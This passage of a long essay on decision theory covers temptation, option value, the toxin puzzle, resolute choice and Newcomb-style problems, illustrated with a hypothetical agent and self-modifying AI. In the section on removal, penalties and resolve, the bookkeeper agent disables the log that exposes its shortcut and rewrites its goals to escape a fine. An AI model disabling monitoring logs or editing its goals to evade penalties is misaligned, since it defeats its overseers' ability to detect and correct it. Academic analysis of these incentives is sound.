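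A preference for smaller menus does not prove that an agent is tempted, because the agent may instead dislike long lists or fear how others will respond to its having a certain option. Some tempted agents also violate set betweenness. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) describes a dieter who wants to eat broccoli and will crave either cake or crisps, but doesn't know which. If the menu has broccoli and one snack, there is an even chance that the dieter will crave that snack. If it has both snacks, the dieter is certain to crave one of them. In the paper's example, broccoli alone is worth 3, broccoli with either snack is worth 1.5, and all three together are worth 0. The full menu is therefore worse than either of the two smaller menus that combine to form it, which set betweenness rules out.

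Removing the wrong option can also make an agent worse off. In another of their examples, the dieter is glad to find frozen yoghurt on a menu that already has ice cream, because the yoghurt is a less damaging way to give in. The bookkeeper might have a similar compromise, such as flagging the mismatched entries for someone else to trace. Suppose that overwriting has $u=4$ and $v=8$ as before, that flagging has $u=8$ and $v=6$, and that the bookkeeper has an even chance of being tempted. If it is not tempted, it works and gets 10. If it is tempted, a menu of working and overwriting is worth 4, and adding flagging makes the menu worth $(8+6)-8=6$. Flagging therefore raises the menu's average value from 7 to 8. If the bookkeeper could not remove overwriting, it would make itself worse off by removing flagging.

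An option can be useful and tempting at once. Suppose tool B still yields 8 in the second situation, but in the first it tempts the agent with strength $t$ while being no use there. The pair is then worth

$$\tfrac12(10-t)+\tfrac12\cdot 8=9-\tfrac t2$$

as long as the agent resists. At $t=3$ this is 7.5, still well above the 5 that A is worth alone. If B costs nothing else to keep, deleting it pays only when $t$ is above 8. Knowing that a tool will be a temptation is therefore not enough to justify deleting it. The agent also has to ask how often it will need the tool for something legitimate.

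### Deletions that the agent cannot undo

So far, deleting B has meant losing it for good. Suppose instead that the agent can restore B for a price $R$ once it learns that it needs it. Deleting B at the outset is then worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12(8-R)=9-\tfrac R2$$

for any $R$ up to 8. If keeping B costs $c$, deletion pays when $c$ is above $R/2$. With a restoration price of 2, an agent should delete B to save anything more than 1. With a price of 8 or more, restoring B is pointless and the threshold goes back to 4. An irreversible deletion needs the stronger case because the agent pays for a mistake in full.

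If B is a permission rather than a capability, someone else must agree to restore it. Suppose asking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, but the authoriser grants only half of all requests. The expected payoff from deleting B is then $5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 8=7$, so deleting B is better only if keeping it would reduce the payoff by more than 2.

Environmental economists reached the general result while thinking about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a model that he and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974, the same year as related work by Claude Henry. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it and decide later. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits by their averages takes the larger of two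 averages. One who waits for the news takes the average of the larger benefit in each case. The difference is the *option value*,

$$E[\max]-\max E,$$

and it is never negative. Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits by their averages "may seem irrational", but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so.

For the two tools this is $9-5=4$. Fisher shows that it has the same form as the value of postponing an investment, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had compared to a financial option to buy a share. It can be read as the value of information or as the value of flexibility. Fisher reconciles the two readings by pointing out that each is worthless without the other, because there is no gain in postponing a decision if no new information is coming, or in getting information after the decision is made.

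According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. The same rule can guide an agent deciding whether to delete tool B. If keeping B loses the agent 0.5 a week and it will know its situation in three weeks, waiting loses 1.5 and preserves an option worth 4, so the agent should keep B. If the news will take ten weeks, waiting loses 5 and the agent should delete B now. Timing doesn't matter when reversal is free. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes this point about firms, which in that case need only compare current revenue with the current cost of capital.

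This argument for waiting assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the agent does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher were considering cases in which information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops it. But an agent might be able to learn whether it needs B only by working without it. It would then learn nothing by keeping B for another month, and the best course may be to remove B for a trial period, with a way of getting it back.

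Choices of degree are less clear-cut than all-or-nothing ones. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back from an irreversible step applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when the decision-maker is very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. That reluctance could matter when an agent is deciding how much of its budget or access to give up, if holding back would leave it badly short now.

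Temptation, by contrast, is a reason to make deletion hard to reverse, since deleting a tool doesn't protect an agent that can restore it during a lapse. A notice period before the tool is restored can block temptation and still meet a real need, provided that the need appears earlier than the temptation or lasts longer. When neither is true, the agent has to decide whether it would be worse to lack the tool when it is needed or to have it when tempted.

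### Situations nobody thought of

All these figures depend on the agent having thought of the situations that matter. Suppose it has overlooked the second situation and is certain of facing the first. It then values A at 10, B at 0 and the pair at 10, so it will delete B if keeping it has any drawback, however small. This calculation is correct given the agent's beliefs, but under the true odds, deleting B loses 4 in expected value.

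One reply is that an agent can value flexibility without foreseeing specific events, as long as it foresees that its options might turn out to be worth more or less than they now seem. Kreps reinterpreted his own theorem this way in 1992, and Dekel and colleagues give this idea as their main motivation. Their agent can describe only one future event, "something happens", and knows that the description is incomplete. It can still consider the possible payoffs of its acts, much as a traveller packs a penknife without a use in mind. Nehring (1999) likewise treats a taste for flexibility as a possible sign that the agent anticipates contingencies it cannot foresee.

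This reply helps an agent that knows its list is incomplete, but not one that wrongly believes its list is complete, because that agent sees no need for flexibility. Even for the first agent, it is somewhat unclear what the theorem establishes. If the agent foresees how good or bad its acts might turn out to be, it is hard to say what remains unforeseen. If it does not, the list of tastes is only a convenient description of its choices, and such a description can fit badly informed choices. Dekel and colleagues "remain agnostic" between these readings.

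An agent that suspects gaps in its list could set aside some probability for unlisted situations. Suppose it gives them 10% and guesses that in such a situation B would yield 20 and A nothing. The pair is then worth $0.9\cdot 9+0.1\cdot 20=10.1$ and A alone is worth 4.5, so deleting B is now worthwhile only if the burden of keeping it exceeds 5.6. But both the 10% and the 20 are guesses. With a large enough guess the agent would never delete anything, and it might just as well be tempted into doing damage with B in an unlisted situation. The agent's own record of surprises is a better guide. If it has often needed tools that it expected not to need, it should require a larger benefit before deleting the next one.

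Another reply is to test the agent's foresight by comparing the menus it chooses with what it later chooses from them. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use this comparison to characterise both the agent that correctly anticipates its later choices and the agent that completely overlooks some of the tastes it turns out to have. If an agent placed no value on keeping B but then uses it half the time, it overlooked the second situation. The same comparison distinguishes a naive agent from an untempted one. Both value a menu of work and the shortcut at 10 beforehand, but only the naive agent later takes the shortcut.

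The comparison works only while the option is still available. An agent that has deleted B can no longer use B, so the record that would have corrected its forecast ends when it deletes the option. Logging each time the agent tries to use a missing tool or asks for it back would recover part of that record, but only for uses the agent still thinks of after the tool is gone.

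## The toxin puzzle and being held to a plan

The bookkeeper would not need to give up its write access if it could decide to finish the job and then do so. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that tests whether a decision alone can have that effect. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you do. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can then change your mind about drinking and still keep it.

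The money is harder to get than it first looks. If at midnight you are planning to take the million and pour the toxin away, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. Planning to intend it now and change your mind in the morning fails too, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink tomorrow afternoon. Perhaps you will really have to drink it, which would still be a good bargain. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't affect that. You will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to do it.

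Kavka's contract forbids you to create extra incentives to drink, such as promising a friend that you will, signing away your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you refuse. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Nobody has had the offer before, so unlike in Newcomb's problem, there is no record of past players to show whether the winners were the ones who drank.

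Suppose the million is worth 100 and the illness is worth −1. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 99, and failing to form the intention is worth 0. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth 100, but nobody can adopt that as a plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts that it won't drink, so it can't form the intention and gets 0. A resolute chooser forms the intention, drinks and gets 99. A naive chooser doesn't understand its own position, so it might sincerely intend to drink without asking whether it would, then pour the toxin away and get 100.

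### Kavka and Gauthier on whether to drink

Kavka concludes that you can't intend to drink the toxin, or at least would find it extremely difficult. He treats an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. The million is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink. We can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, and the same is true of beliefs.

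Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that you should drink. He starts from a story adapted from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both do better if they harvest together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and once he has had his neighbour's help, he gains nothing by returning it. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so both harvest alone. The farmer could get help by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will return it, but he can't be sincere if he expects to have sufficient reason to break his word. (Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who must convince a driver that he will pay on arrival, has the same problem.)

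Gauthier thinks the farmer goes wrong by judging each act separately. The farmer could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he can't choose to do both as a single course of action. Of the courses he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier therefore evaluates ways of deliberating by their whole effect on the agent's life, including the acts they make possible. A way of deliberating that leads you to drink the toxin also lets you win the million, so on his view drinking is rational.

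Someone might reply that you should consider the whole course of action at midnight and only the drink itself in the afternoon. Gauthier answers that if you know at midnight that you will deliberate this way, you can't sincerely intend to drink. Another critic says that you should convince yourself, falsely, that drinking is rational. Gauthier objects that rationality would then have to undermine itself, and that his own account avoids this. He also points out that you would accept a night strapped to a couch with a tube of toxin in your mouth if that won the million, and that making up your mind to drink would win it with less misery.

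I expect this argument to persuade only someone who already judges acts by the procedure that produces them. Kavka can agree that people disposed to drink end up richer and still say that each of them drinks for no good reason. Gauthier's premise that a rational agent should not do worse because of its rationality is attractive, but he admits it can't hold in every case, because agents deliberate at different times.

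He also needs to say when an agent may break its word. Under his test, the agent keeps a commitment if it expects to do at least as well by keeping it as it would have done by making no commitment at all. Drinking the toxin leaves you with 99, compared with 0 if you had made no commitment, so you drink. If you foolishly promised to meet a friend when you need the time to prepare for a crucial interview, keeping the promise is worse than never having made it, so you may break it. But if you offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100 as long as you are better off than with no deal.

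Threats usually fail this test. If a threat doesn't work, carrying it out leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier's agent therefore seems able to give sincere assurances but not to make sincere threats. Gauthier found this slightly embarrassing because he had previously defended nuclear deterrence.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, shows why some test of this kind is necessary. Two men on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the second, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If every act that comes from a useful disposition were rational, it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier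 once accepted this conclusion but later changed his view. Under the test above, the second man should hand over the coconut, assuming that death is worse for him than never having become someone who ignores threats. But if the first man can see that the second would give way in that case, the second loses some of the protection he wanted.

### Can a decision create a reason?

If deciding to do something gave an agent a reason to do it, people could create reasons out of nothing. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Verbeek discusses John Broome's attempt to avoid it. According to Broome, someone who has decided to go home has no new reason to go home. They are only required either to go or to give up the decision. On this view, you don't have to drink the toxin, because you can give up your decision as soon as the money arrives. Verbeek objects that nothing would then keep plans stable.

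He thinks decisions sometimes do create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. When the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, although before she decided, she could just as fairly have assigned heads to Jane and tails to Peter. Govert den Hartogh allows a more limited kind of bootstrapping. He compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient has reason to follow as long as the doctor is better placed to judge.

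Neither kind of reason supports drinking the toxin, because pouring it away treats nobody unfairly and your judgement in the afternoon is as good as it was at midnight. Adopting a plan can give an agent a reason to carry it out when the plan settles what is fair or guards against mistakes. It is much less clear that it does so when, as here, the only benefit came from having the intention.

### Later regret and cooperation between selves

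Michael Bratman's theory of planning gives people reason to keep many of their plans without requiring them to drink the toxin. Plans let people with limited time and attention settle large questions first and leave the details for later. Someone who has decided to attend a conference still has to choose a train, but no longer considers attending a faculty meeting on the same day. This works only if people do not keep reopening the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman also considers how the agent will view the choice once the plan is over, and counts an expectation of regret as a reason not to abandon the plan.

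Warren Quinn's self-torturer illustrates the appeal to regret. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and every week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money, yet the highest settings are so painful that no amount of money would make them worthwhile. If he plans to stop at setting 15 but moves to 16 because he prefers one more payment, he will move to 17, 18 and beyond for the same reason. He will regret abandoning the plan, so Bratman says he should stick to it.

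If you take the million and pour the toxin away, you will be glad the next day rather than regret it, which is why Bratman and Gauthier disagree about the puzzle. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether even the self-torturer needs a plan. He has to stop early enough, but no particular setting is the right one. Stopping at 16 would do him no harm, even if he had planned to stop at 15.

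Edward McClennen, like Gauthier, thinks you should drink. He treats resolute choice as an arrangement between the agent's present and later selves that both can endorse. Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, explains that this coordination saves resources both selves value, such as those the bookkeeper would use to give up its write access. Your afternoon self, too, is better off with the million and the illness than with neither. But it already has the million, so it would do better still by breaking the arrangement. The farmer is in the same position once his crops are harvested.

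The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires the agent to act against its present preference. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to give up gambling but finds, back at the table, that his resolution is only a memory and nothing stops him from playing. The resolution has lost its force simply because it is in the past, not because he is weak-willed. Ferrero adds that even if a resolution kept its force over time, anyone who can bind himself by an act of will can release himself in the same way.

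One reply is that people can act against their preferences. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, as Verbeek holds, then someone can prefer the bar and still go home. That makes resolute choice possible, but it doesn't make it rational. Another reply is that the agent might simply like being consistent. McClennen rejects this because resoluteness would then depend on what the agent happens to like. Piper argues instead that a coherent self is good in itself. Her example is Phoebe, who resolves to drive a sick friend to hospital and later feels inclined to pay for a limousine, which would be less of a burden to her overall. If nothing has changed, Piper thinks Phoebe has a reason to drive her friend herself. The same argument could justify drinking the toxin, but keeping a coherent self seems an odd reason to make yourself ill.

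In later work, Bratman suggests that when an agent should keep to a plan, it may be under rational pressure to change its present preference. If it does, keeping to the plan no longer means acting against what it prefers. But resolute choice is then the same as sophisticated choice, as with the bookkeeper that comes to care about honouring its plan.

### An agent that avoids unknown odds

The two ways of choosing lead to different choices for some agents that depart from expected utility, even if their attitudes never change. Jean-Yves Jaffray shows this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Suppose an agent values a bet of 100 on red at 33.3, but values a bet of 100 on black alone, or on yellow alone, at only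 20.

The agent first chooses between going up and going down, and then someone tosses a coin and draws a ball. If it goes down, it gets 1 for certain, plus 100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow. If it goes up, it sees the coin before choosing a bet. After heads, it can bet on red, or take 2 for certain plus a bet on black. After tails, it can bet on red, or take 2 plus a bet on yellow. (Jaffray leaves the size of these bonuses open.)

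From the start, backing black on heads and yellow on tails has a known chance of winning. If $b$ of the 60 balls are black, the chance is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{b}{90}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{60-b}{90}=\tfrac13,$$

whatever $b$ is. The agent therefore values the plans as follows.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Up, then black on heads or yellow on tails | 35.3 |
| Down | 34.3 |
| Up, then red either way | 33.3 |

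But once the coin has landed heads, black has unknown odds again. The agent now values black with its bonus at 22 and red at 33.3, so it would bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this, rules out the plan worth 35.3 and goes down. However the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn, it gets 1 less than the plan it ruled out would have paid. Jaffray calls such a choice *dominated*.

A resolute agent goes up and keeps to the first plan. Jaffray proposes two ways to implement this for successive selves that cooperate to some extent. In the weaker version, each self refuses only acts that appear solely in dominated plans. This removes the option of going down, but the later selves still bet on red. The agent thus avoids a dominated plan by adopting one it valued less at the start. Jaffray also gives a larger tree in which this method still produces a dominated plan.

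In the stronger version, a program generates a manageable list of undominated plans, and each self accepts any plan that falls short of its own best available option by no more than a fixed amount. In this example, the later selves accept the first plan if they tolerate a loss of 11.3, the difference between 33.3 and 22. If they tolerate less, the agent falls back on red.

Either way, the agent can no longer decide by looking only at what lies ahead. If the bet on offer after tails had also been on black, the odds of the combined plan would have been unknown, and the agent would probably have done best to plan on red. The right bet after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have done after tails, even though the coin can no longer land tails. Updateless choice similarly depends on possibilities that are now closed.

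### Removal, penalties and resolve

There are three ways to hold an agent to a plan: remove the alternatives, penalise departure, or rely on the agent's resolve. Ferrero compares them using a lecturer who decides to spill ink tomorrow to illustrate a point about intentional action. If she leaves herself no alternative, or hires someone to kill her if she doesn't do it, she may spill the ink reluctantly. If she relies on her decision, she spills it because she still finds it worth doing. Ferrero thinks decisions normally work because the reasons behind them last, so people can trust their memory of having thought the matter through. The toxin case is unusual because the agent never had a reason to drink the toxin that could last until the afternoon.

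An agent that can modify itself may be able to undo each of these arrangements. Next week the bookkeeper will value the shortcut at 12 and finishing at 8, so it will gain 4 by departing from its plan. Removing its write access holds it to the plan only if restoring the access would cost it more than 4. A fine of 5 would also be enough, unless the bookkeeper could disable the log that exposes the shortcut. If the fine is $P$, disabling it costs $D$ and the gain from departure is $g$, the fine works only when

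$$\min(P,D)>g.$$

If the fine is 5 and disabling the log costs 3, the bookkeeper disables the log and takes the shortcut. It would do the same if the fine were 500. The bookkeeper might also rewrite its goals so that it no longer minded the fine. But if it judged that edit by its original preferences, the fine would still count as a loss.

A program that can modify itself could win the million by writing "drink tomorrow" into its own decision rule before midnight, but only if it also loses the ability or the wish to reverse the edit. The scanner would then detect a real disposition to drink. If the program can delete that line in the morning and expects to want to, it can't count on drinking and is no better off than you were. Losing the ability to delete the line would be another case of removing an alternative. Gauthier's agent needs no such edit, because it sees no reason to go back on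 its plan.

This difference also matters to anyone who approves another agent's plan. They can inspect a lock or a fine, but to confirm the agent's resolve they would need something like the billionaire's scanner, or a long record of the agent keeping to its plans when it could have gained by departing from them.

### New information or just a later date

Any sensible theory of planning lets an agent respond to bad news. Gauthier accepts that someone may reasonably change their mind if they learn that the situation isn't what they thought or has developed differently from what they had reason to expect, or if their values change. Verbeek says that plans should resist reconsideration unless there is new information. When Ulysses decides to go home, he already expects to prefer the bar once he is outside it. When he comes to prefer it, he has learned nothing that he hadn't already taken into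 account.

The million dollars arriving in your account isn't new information in this sense either, because your plan already assumed it. A useful check is whether the agent would have included the exception in its original plan if it had thought of it. A traveller would include "turn back if the bridge is down" but not "turn back if I no longer feel like going". The check is less helpful when the agent's values have changed for good reasons, because the earlier self may have been wrong.

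Suppose a plan pays 10 if all goes well and −20 in a bad case. The bad case has a 10% chance, and the agent can discover it midway and drop the plan for a payoff of 0. An agent that carries out the plan whatever happens can expect

$$0.9\cdot 10+0.1\cdot(-20)=7.$$

An agent that drops the plan exactly when the case is bad can expect $0.9\cdot 10=9$. But suppose that it also wrongly drops the plan in 30% of good cases. It then gets only $0.9\cdot 0.7\cdot 10=6.3$ and would have done better to be rigid. If $w$ is the share of good cases in which it wrongly drops the plan, rigidity wins when

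$$9(1-w)<7,$$

that is, when $w$ is above 2/9, or about 22%. An agent that misses some bad cases can afford even fewer mistakes. If it notices only half of them, the threshold falls to 1/9.

The best remedy depends on why the agent drops good plans. Suppose it does so from temptation, because halfway through, dropping the plan would gain it 4 by its preferences at that time. A fine of 5 for dropping the plan would prevent this, but would still let the agent drop the plan to avoid a loss of 20. The agent would pay the fine only in the bad 10% of cases, so its expected payoff would be $9-0.5=8.5$.

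| How the agent is held | Expected payoff | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.3 | nothing |
| Dropping the plan is impossible | 7 | the agent can't restore the option cheaply |
| A fine of 5 for dropping it | 8.5 | the agent can't disable the fine cheaply |
| Resolve, with an exception for the bad case | 9 | the agent really is resolute and recognises the bad case |

A fine doesn't help if the agent drops good plans because it mistakes them for bad ones, since it believes it is avoiding a loss of 20. It would do better to check whenever it wants to drop the plan, which happens in 37% of cases, the 10% that are bad and the 27% that only look bad. A check that costs 1 and is always right would bring its expected payoff to $9-0.37=8.63$. Sometimes there is no time to check. Verbeek thinks an agent under time pressure may have reason to stick to its earlier decision even when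 it has learned something new, because the pressure makes it more likely to make a mistake.

### A price on changing the plan

In this example, the agent can only continue the plan or stop, but agents can often repair a plan or replace it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), by Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, models this choice. In the model, repair takes more resources and works less well as the damage spreads, while a new plan always takes the same resources. The agent should therefore repair slight damage and replan after severe damage. If a new plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the old plan while that is still worthwhile and otherwise abandon the goal. The paper's numerical checks test the model's mathematics, not the behaviour of real agents.

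The model also includes a *stability price* $\sigma$, which the agent pays for each unit of difference between the old plan and the new one. It represents the trouble that a change causes for people who have approved the plan or are relying on it. Suppose a new plan would be worth 40, cost 3 to make and change eight actions. Repairing the old one would cost 2, change two actions and produce a plan worth 36. Repair is at least as good when

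$$36-2-2\sigma\;\geq\;40-3-8\sigma,$$

so the agent should keep the worse plan if $\sigma$ is at least 0.5. If new plans cost nothing to make, the threshold rises to 1. Tewari concludes that as planning becomes cheaper, an agent will discard its plan after almost every disturbance unless something makes it pay for the disruption to others. The stability price is a penalty for departure, and a self-modifying agent may be able to evade it like any other.

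How the steps of a plan depend on each other also affects how easily the agent can keep it. If ten actions form a single chain, a failure at a random point means rechecking the failed action and every later one, which is 5.5 actions on average. If they form five separate chains of two, the average is 1.5. An agent that wants to preserve an approved plan through small failures should therefore avoid unnecessary dependencies between steps.

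When every revision carries a penalty, Tewari's agent will keep following a slightly outdated plan that it would not choose if it were starting again. It does this to avoid the penalty, though its behavior could look like resolve. Without the penalty, Tewari's agent would switch to the better plan, while a resolute agent would keep the plan it had adopted unless it learned something that gave it a reason to change.

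## Newcomb's problem and the agent that can change how it decides

Kavka's billionaire paid for an intention, but in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the money depends on a prediction of what you will do. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

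Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Your choice can't change what is already in the box. If the chance that it is full is $p$, taking it alone gives you an expected $1{,}000{,}000p$, and taking both gives you $1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000$. CDT therefore recommends taking both, whatever $p$ is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, so EDT recommends taking one. On average, people who take one box receive

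$$0.99\cdot 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000,$$

and people who take both receive

$$0.01\cdot 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

Suppose that, before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent can bind itself to take one box. The binding would influence her prediction, so under CDT the whole gain counts in its favor, and the agent would pay up to 979,000 for it. Once she has made her prediction, the binding's only effect would be to lose the agent 1,000. The agent would then refuse the binding even if it were free, and if already bound would pay up to 1,000 to escape. Unlike the hyperbolic agent or the tired bookkeeper, it has the same preferences throughout, and it has learned nothing about what is in the box. It values the binding differently only because the prediction is now in the past.

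Binding itself beforehand to take one box benefits the agent even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If her accuracy is $q$, binding raises the agent's expected winnings by $(2q-1)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-1{,}000$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above 50.05%.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) contrasts Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. A CDT agent would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because the binding couldn't remove the lesion. In both cases the agent's act is correlated with something it can't change, but the CDT agent's willingness to bind itself in Newcomb's problem shows that the cases differ.

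### An agent that is about to be copied

A self-modifying agent can commit itself to a future choice by rewriting its decision rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff.

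CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth

$$3p+(1-p)=2p+1.$$

The agent defects, the copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite its rule at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite its own rule at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, adding the instruction "cooperate with my copy" causes the copy to have the same instruction. The agent would get 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the edit if making it reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1.

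If the agent doesn't make the edit then, CDT recommends against making it at time 3. By that point the copy exists separately, so editing one agent has no causal effect on the other. An agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 whatever the copy does. Both agents therefore keep their rules and defect.

When the copies decide whether to make an edit, they go through the same reasoning, so they reach the same answer. CDT leaves this connection out because it isn't causal. Its advice would be right for an outside programmer who could secretly edit just one of the copies at time 3. If the other copy were going to cooperate, changing this one to defect would raise its payoff from 2 to 3.

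### What causal decision theory would turn itself into

A CDT agent that can edit its rule has good reason to replace it, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the replacement would still be faulty. At time $t$, CDT recommends becoming an agent that will always do what would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at $t$. This successor cooperates with copies made after $t$ and takes one box if the predictor makes her prediction after $t$, but it defects against copies that already existed at $t$ and takes both boxes if she had already made her prediction by then.

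Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Monday and fills one set of boxes. The agent can rewrite its decision rule on Tuesday. A second predictor examines the agent on Wednesday and fills another set, and the agent opens both sets on Friday. An *updateless* agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving its present information, which here means before Monday.

| Agent | Monday's boxes | Wednesday's boxes | Expected total |
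|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never modified | takes both: 11,000 | takes both: 11,000 | 22,000 |
| CDT, modified on Tuesday | takes both: 11,000 | takes one: 990,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Updateless | takes one: 990,000 | takes one: 990,000 | 1,980,000 |

The CDT agent could have written the updateless rule into itself on Tuesday, but it had no reason to. The predictor from Monday had already filled her boxes by then, so adopting a rule that leaves the 1,000 behind would only have lost the agent that amount.

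This fault may cost the agent much more than that, because anyone with its original source code can put it in a problem that began before it modified itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and could release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each. The system can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident of being paid. The system has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides.

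If the system could be relied on to edit itself so that it would refuse to pay, the researcher would leave it alone. But the researcher predicts its behaviour from the old code, and a CDT agent assumes that an edit now can't affect that prediction. If it were certain that the virus was coming anyway, it would expect the edit to make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the edit. It would reject the edit even if the researcher hadn't obtained the code yet, because the prediction will depend on the original version, which no later edit can change.

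### The hitchhiker and functional decision theory

Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take them to town only if they will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce this, but she can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying brings no further benefit, so CDT recommends not paying. EDT agrees, because the hitchhiker already knows that they are safe. If survival is worth $1,000,000, an agent that would pay can expect

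$$0.99\cdot(1{,}000{,}000-1{,}000)=989{,}010,$$

while one that wouldn't can expect only 10,000. Either a CDT agent or an EDT agent would therefore gladly bind itself to pay before meeting the driver.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent with the right decision rule does not need to bind itself. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both calculators give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. The driver's judgement of the hitchhiker is like the second calculator's answer. If the hitchhiker's procedure outputs "pay", the driver has probably predicted this, so an FDT agent pays.

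FDT builds on the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and it departs from CDT in two ways. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by writing down what each theory maximises. If $D$ is the agent's act, $\tilde D$ is the policy that produces it, $O$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its utility, then

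$$\begin{aligned}\text{EDT:}\quad & E[U\mid D=d,\;O=o]\\ \text{CDT:}\quad & E[U\mid do(D=d),\;O=o]\\ \text{FDT:}\quad & E[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)].\end{aligned}$$

The $do$ means that the agent imagines setting a value from outside and changing only what depends on it. FDT is updateless because it sets the whole policy and leaves out $O$. It also assumes that a change in the agent's policy would change the policy of anyone running the same procedure. CDT could be made updateless without this assumption.

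| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects you to leave the thousand behind when you can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because it would take one box if it couldn't see inside. An FDT agent never has to pay to avoid information in this way.

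According to Soares and Fallenstein, updateless CDT still pays the researcher who has the original code, so avoiding that loss also requires FDT's second idea, which nobody has fully worked out. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if a procedure that outputs "pay" output something else is like asking what would happen if the sum of those two numbers were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical problem because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

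### Can the best act and the best disposition come apart?

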